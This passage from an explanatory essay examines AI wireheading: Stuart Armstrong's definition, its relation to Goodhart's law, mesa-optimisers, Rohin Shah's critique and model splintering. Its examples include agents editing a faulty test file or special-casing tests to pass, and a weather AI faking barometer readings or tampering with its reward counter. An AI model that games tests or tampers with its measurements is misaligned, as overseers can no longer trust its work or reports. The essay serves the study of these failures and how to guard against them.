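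*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which one task is to write a function that recognises palindromes, ignoring case and punctuation. One test contradicts this specification because it passes only if the function rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said they would accept the task when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if an agent edited the file or wrote a special case for the contradictory test. In one variant, the researchers also told the agents explicitly that the specification took priority.

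The goal is therefore a function that follows the specification, and the test file is a narrow channel because it covers only a few of the phrases someone might enter. If an agent that hasn't written a working function rewrites the file so that every test passes automatically, all four of Armstrong's conditions hold. If the agent instead only corrects the answer that the faulty test expects, it disobeys an instruction, and the experiment counts this as cheating. But the tests then measure the goal better than before, so under the fourth condition this isn't wireheading, just as recalibrating a faulty barometer wouldn't be.

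Special cases are closer to the small domes. A function that just stores answers for the tested phrases is right only for those phrases. If it handles every phrase correctly except the one about Panama, the agent has done nearly all of the task and changed one answer to pass a bad test. Armstrong's definition doesn't clearly settle whether that mixture counts as wireheading, but it can be applied here even though no reward is involved. The tests determined whether the researchers would accept the work, and Armstrong requires only that a channel carry information about the goal.

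## How it relates to Goodhart's law, and whether the category is useful

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now covers much more than that, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures into four types. The weather AI examples are not from that paper.

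| Type | How the measure and the goal come apart | An example with the weather AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | The AI favours a method that did well in trials partly because a barometer was reading too high |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old link fails | The AI fills the atmosphere with CO₂, and high pressure no longer goes with pleasant weather |
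| Causal | Whoever is optimising the measure breaks the link by intervening | The AI sets the barometers to read high |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals breaks the link | Officials with a bonus for high pressure tamper with their local barometer |

Manheim and Garrabrant don't mention wireheading, but it most resembles their causal type of Goodhart's law. In one subtype, "metric manipulation", the optimiser sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. An AI that rewrites its reward counter does the same. In another subtype, the optimiser changes something on the causal path from the goal to the measure. The small domes fit this subtype, because the air beside a barometer normally passes on the pressure of the atmosphere, and the AI has replaced that air.

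The type also depends on who manipulates the measure. If the teacher didn't choose the measure but is responding to somebody else's incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the case as adversarial. They call it a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, the incentive adds the measure to the agent's existing goals, whereas a weather AI that wants only reward had no earlier goal. Its wireheading is adversarial because the AI manipulates a measure its designers chose, and it is also causal because of how the manipulation breaks the link between the measure and what it was meant to track.

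But the causal type is much wider than wireheading. It includes a teacher who trains general exam technique, which makes one test a worse guide to how pupils will do on another. The CO₂ plan could also belong to it. High pressure usually comes with fine weather because the air is sinking, and adding gas doesn't make air sink.

### Is all wireheading Goodharting?

Dagon, commenting on the January 2019 post about the tester and the button, treated "wirehead" as shorthand for Goodhart's law. In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested that wireheading might be only a subset of Goodhart's law. By November he was sure that every case of wireheading is a case of Goodharting, but not the reverse. The original version of *Defining AI wireheading* omitted the first half of this claim, and Armstrong added it after a comment made him notice the omission.

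Armstrong argues that wireheading is a form of Goodharting, because an AI that wireheads maximises a proxy instead of the intended objective.

The first step depends on the agent's reason for manipulating the channel, which the four conditions leave out. Suppose the weather AI has picked up an unrelated aim, such as keeping a radio band quiet, and shuts down the barometers because they transmit on that band. The designers want higher pressure, and the AI does nothing to bring it about. It has manipulated a set of small instruments, which no longer measure anything. All four conditions hold, but the AI gains nothing from the readings, so it isn't maximising a proxy. Taken literally, the definition counts this as wireheading even though it isn't Goodharting.

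Few people would call it wireheading, and Armstrong probably wouldn't either. His informal description has the AI taking control of the measuring system, which suggests that the AI does this to raise its score. A fifth condition would exclude this case by requiring that the agent manipulate the channel because doing so raises something it is optimising. Applying that condition means finding out what the agent is optimising, which is easy for a program that plans with a written reward function and harder for a trained network. Some of Metoyer's agents used the reset less often than they would have by choosing at random, so it would be difficult to show that they used it for the reward.

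The second step depends on what Goodharting means. Armstrong distinguishes two versions of the law in *All I know is Goodhart* (October 2019). Let U be the true objective, V the proxy, and W = U − V the difference between them. In the weak version, W isn't zero, so maximising V is not the same as maximising U. In the strong version, maximising V does harm:

E(U | π\*) < E(U | π₀)

where E is an expected value, π\* is the policy that is best for V, and π₀ is some default policy, such as doing nothing. Replacing U by V + W and rearranging gives

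E(W | π₀) − E(W | π\*) > E(V | π\*) − E(V | π₀).

W, the goal that the proxy stands in for, has to fall by more than the proxy rises. Armstrong's example is a factory that is meant to make nails but is measured by how many straight pieces of metal it produces. As a powerful agent takes over the world's metal production, the count keeps rising while the number of real nails falls sharply.

Wireheading can differ from the nail factory case. Suppose the average air pressure is 1,013 hectopascals and the barometers agree, but the AI then sets them all to 1,063. If U is the real pressure and V the average reading, V rises by 50, U stays the same, and W falls by 50. The strong version doesn't hold, because it requires W to fall by more than 50. The AI has achieved nothing, but people are no worse off than if it had stayed switched off. With a fuller account of what people want, the strong version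 could easily hold, for instance if the AI fought off anyone who came to repair the barometers. Armstrong's subset claim requires only the weak version, and it is true once the fifth condition is added.

### Goodharting that leaves the instruments alone

Armstrong uses teaching to the test as an example of Goodharting without wireheading. A school that wants good results drills its pupils in particular skills and has them memorise certain facts. He says this isn't wireheading in typical schools, because teachers would do much the same anyway and nobody has gained control of a narrow channel. He allows that extreme cases could be wireheading but doesn't describe one. A school whose pupils memorised the letters of a leaked answer key would probably qualify, since their marks would carry no information about their knowledge of the subject.

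His *When Goodharting is optimal* (December 2019) gives an example with no measuring instrument to interfere with. Each turn, a robot can move one square left or right, or stay where it is. One possible reward function rewards it for every turn on the left square, and another for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a slightly higher probability to the first function being correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which looks like a gross overreaction to a small difference in probability.

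Armstrong argues that, judged in advance, this policy is the better one under both reward functions. Before anyone knows which function will be more likely, each has an even chance of being the one the robot maximizes full time. If the robot instead goes back and forth, it wastes turns on the middle square. Staying n turns at each end means spending n out of every 2n + 2 turns on each end square. That is a quarter of the time for n = 1 and 45 percent for n = 9, and it is always less than the expected half under the one-sided policy.

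Armstrong concludes that the robot's behaviour isn't really a problem, which makes it an awkward example of Goodharting without wireheading. Teaching to the test and the CO₂ plan are better examples. The robot is more useful for explaining when Goodharting is dangerous. According to Armstrong, people fear Goodharting because they know things about their real preferences that the robot's situation leaves out. The ideal reward function is usually complicated, so a learner that favours simple explanations will assign it a low probability. It may also be harder to satisfy than the other candidates, in which case the learner will put its effort into those. Both dangers are acute in wireheading, because "make this counter go up" is about as simple as a goal can be and, for an AI with access to the counter, about as easy.

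### A goal learned in training

The commenter who prompted Armstrong's addition was thinking of mesa-optimisers and put wireheading in a different, broader category. Mesa-optimisers are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Training rewards such a system for one objective, but the system may learn to pursue another that correlated with it during training.

Suppose training rewards higher air pressure. More air also blocks more cosmic radiation, so an AI that had learned to protect the ground from radiation would do well in training. Later it might enclose the Earth in an iron shell, even if it had no radiation sensors. An AI that had learned to maximise the pressure near all barometers would put them under a pressurised dome, or destroy all but one and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. A third might have learned to raise the number on one particular chip.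 The commenter would call the behaviour wireheading when the learned goal concerns the AI's own workings.

Armstrong agreed that wireheading was a special case of this, but the two ideas don't match very well. He counts the faked barometers as clear wireheading, although they aren't part of the AI's own workings. The goal also doesn't have to be learned. The commenter conceded in passing that one could build an agent to maximise some feature of its own circuits, and the chess program that fixes its sensor is close to that. Learning a proxy is one way for an AI to end up wireheading, and probably an important one for systems that people train instead of writing by hand. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* similarly notes in a footnote that the reward function isn't necessarily what the trained system is after.

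If wireheading arises this way, guarding the reward counter may be the wrong precaution. An AI with full access to the counter would still leave it alone unless it had learned to value it, in which case it would keep looking for ways past the safeguards.

### Does anyone need the category?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Armstrong's definition in the Alignment Newsletter in November 2019 and used the review to explain why the newsletter rarely discussed wireheading. He saw wireheading as a fuzzy subset of specification gaming, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. He doubted that wireheading was the only kind of specification gaming that could lead to catastrophe. He also said he would be surprised if a solution to all wireheading didn't solve specification gaming too, because he saw no clear enough distinction between the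 two. He thought particular kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, might have their own solutions, but he didn't expect those kinds to be the major sources of risk.

A commenter on the definition raised a similar doubt, arguing that the remedies for Goodhart's law are the same in every case. One can either find a reward function that matches the real goals or use many reward functions with diminishing returns, so that the agent soon gains little more from abusing any one of them. Someone replied in a single sentence that different failures might need different mitigations, depending on the circumstances.

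The commenter's second remedy is evidence for that answer. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong gives the two squares mildly diminishing returns, and the robot then keeps returning to both forever. This works because each reward still depends on where the robot is. An AI that can write to its own reward counters would write high numbers to all of them, however quickly the returns diminished.

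Some precautions also work better against wireheading than against other failures. Adding a satellite that measures air pressure independently would expose the faked barometers and the small domes. It wouldn't expose the CO₂ plan, because the satellite and the barometers would give matching readings. To stop that plan, somebody has to notice that pressure was the wrong thing to ask for. Everitt and colleagues' remedies for tampering have the same limit, because they don't correct a badly chosen reward function.

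Shah's prediction was about complete solutions, and none of this is one, because an AI could tamper with the satellite too. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a more ambitious attempt. A system's prediction of high barometer readings might be based on rising pressure or on someone interfering with the dials. The centre hopes to tell such mechanisms apart by looking at how the predictor works inside, and to show that tampering with sensors always involves a distinct mechanism. It says it will have to find further structure in the problem if distinct mechanisms aren't enough. If the approach worked, it would come close to what Shah said would surprise him. A test for unusual mechanisms would let the CO₂ plan through, because that plan raises the readings by the ordinary mechanism, through heavier air.

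Shah and the commenter who answered the doubt can therefore both be right. Wireheading requires some precautions of its own, which is a good reason to have a word for it. But that doesn't mean anyone can solve it separately, and so far there is little evidence that they can.

### Wireheading as model splintering

Armstrong later moved on to a more general problem. In August 2020 he introduced the term "model splintering" for cases where concepts that work in one model of the world fail in another. He used wireheading as one of many examples.

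In this illustration, an AI sorts red cubes from blue eggs. The objects differ in five ways, such as colour, shape and texture, and the AI has a detector for each. Its model can therefore contain ten features, five for the object itself and five for the detector signals. In training, the signals always match the object. A simplified calculation shows why this is a problem. Let x be 1 if there really is a red cube and 0 if not, and let y be the same for what the detectors show. Consider the reward

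ax + (1 − a)y,

where a is any number from 0 to 1. In training x always equals y, so the reward comes to x whatever a is, and the AI can't learn which a its designers had in mind. If the AI later fools its detectors when there is no cube, then x = 0 and y = 1, and the reward is 1 − a. It could be anything from nothing to the maximum.

Armstrong proposes that the AI notice this split itself. Once its model includes situations in which signals and objects differ, it can see that its old reward has more than one natural extension, and it can ask for more information or follow an automatic rule against wireheading. This method doesn't depend on the channel being narrow. High pressure and breathable air were also correlated until the AI thought of CO₂, so an AI that watched for splits would have reason to stop and ask about the CO₂ plan too.

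In May 2021 he imagined how a robot might go through this process repeatedly. The robot starts out shooting at anything blue. It notices that most blue things are dyed cancer cells, and that its reward doesn't perfectly match the amount of blue it destroys. It infers that its reward roughly approximates destroying cancer, so it acts cautiously and asks its programmers. To guard against wireheading, it also becomes suspicious of any proxy that is "too good", apparently because a real goal is always measured with some error, whereas the reward signal matches itself perfectly. A commenter objected that the robot might have found the one feature that determines everything it needs to know, and would then penalize that feature for being accurate.

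That September, in *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) planned an experiment on the same idea. An agent in a simulated 3D world can't move or look around. It moves objects with a laser and gets a reward for shifting black cubes to the bottom right of its view, where another agent collects them. Then it becomes able to walk about, but learns nothing more about its reward. It could go back to its old position, look straight ahead and carry on as before. Or it could turn its head so that a cube drifts down and to the right in its view, which Armstrong calls the wireheaded extension. He wanted the agent to come up with both interpretations, and others, and then he wanted to find out what it would need to choose the right one.

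Shah commented that this was close to inverse reward design, a method that treats a given reward function as evidence about the intended one. He knew of at least one attempt to scale it up, which had been hard to get working. Adam Gleave replied that other methods that track how likely each possible reward function is should also do well on this problem.

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman returned to wireheading in March 2022. In their example, an AI gets more reward when detectors all over the Earth measure less CO₂ in the atmosphere. Normally the reward tracks what people want, but it stops doing so if the AI hacks its reward signal. They call this model splintering, and say the break might lie in the idea of "measured CO₂", in the link between CO₂ and the reward, or in the link between the reward and its signal. The 2019 definition left the measurement channel unspecified for a similar reason.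 But Armstrong and Gorman also give an example about limiting an AI's side effects, and they propose the same remedy of extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation.

This amounts to conceding much of Shah's point. By 2022 Armstrong was looking for one solution to a family of failures, and he could do that without deciding whether a channel was narrow.

Armstrong still used the category in a September 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, where he described a toy model of wireheading based on pictures of faces. Smiling faces carry the word "happy" and the others carry "sad", until the AI can change the words. He and his colleagues had published a benchmark in which an AI has to notice that the words and faces no longer match and produce several candidates for what its reward could mean. They had started with images and aimed to extend the work to reinforcement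 learning.

In the same interview he said that the wireheaded interpretation is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits perfectly. He thought it could be ruled out fairly easily, and that the next-best candidate would then be close to what people want, at least if the world hadn't changed too much. He called this a strong belief that he hadn't proved. He mentioned a "syntactic" definition of wireheading as one option, meaning roughly a definition based on form alone. Such a definition fits poorly with the inspector and the button, where whether the AI is wireheading depends only on the designers' wishes.

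The perfect fit may be the distinguishing feature that Shah couldn't find. Suppose the weather AI gets its reward from people who judge the weather for themselves. A single low reward for stifling high-pressure air would count against the CO₂ plan, and a single low reward for a faked reading would count against "make the barometers read high". But no example can count against "make the reward high", because every example reaches the AI as a reward. This applies only to tampering with the reward itself, one of the kinds for which Shah had already allowed a separate solution. The barometer and dome examples, which Armstrong wrote his definition to include, don't have this feature.
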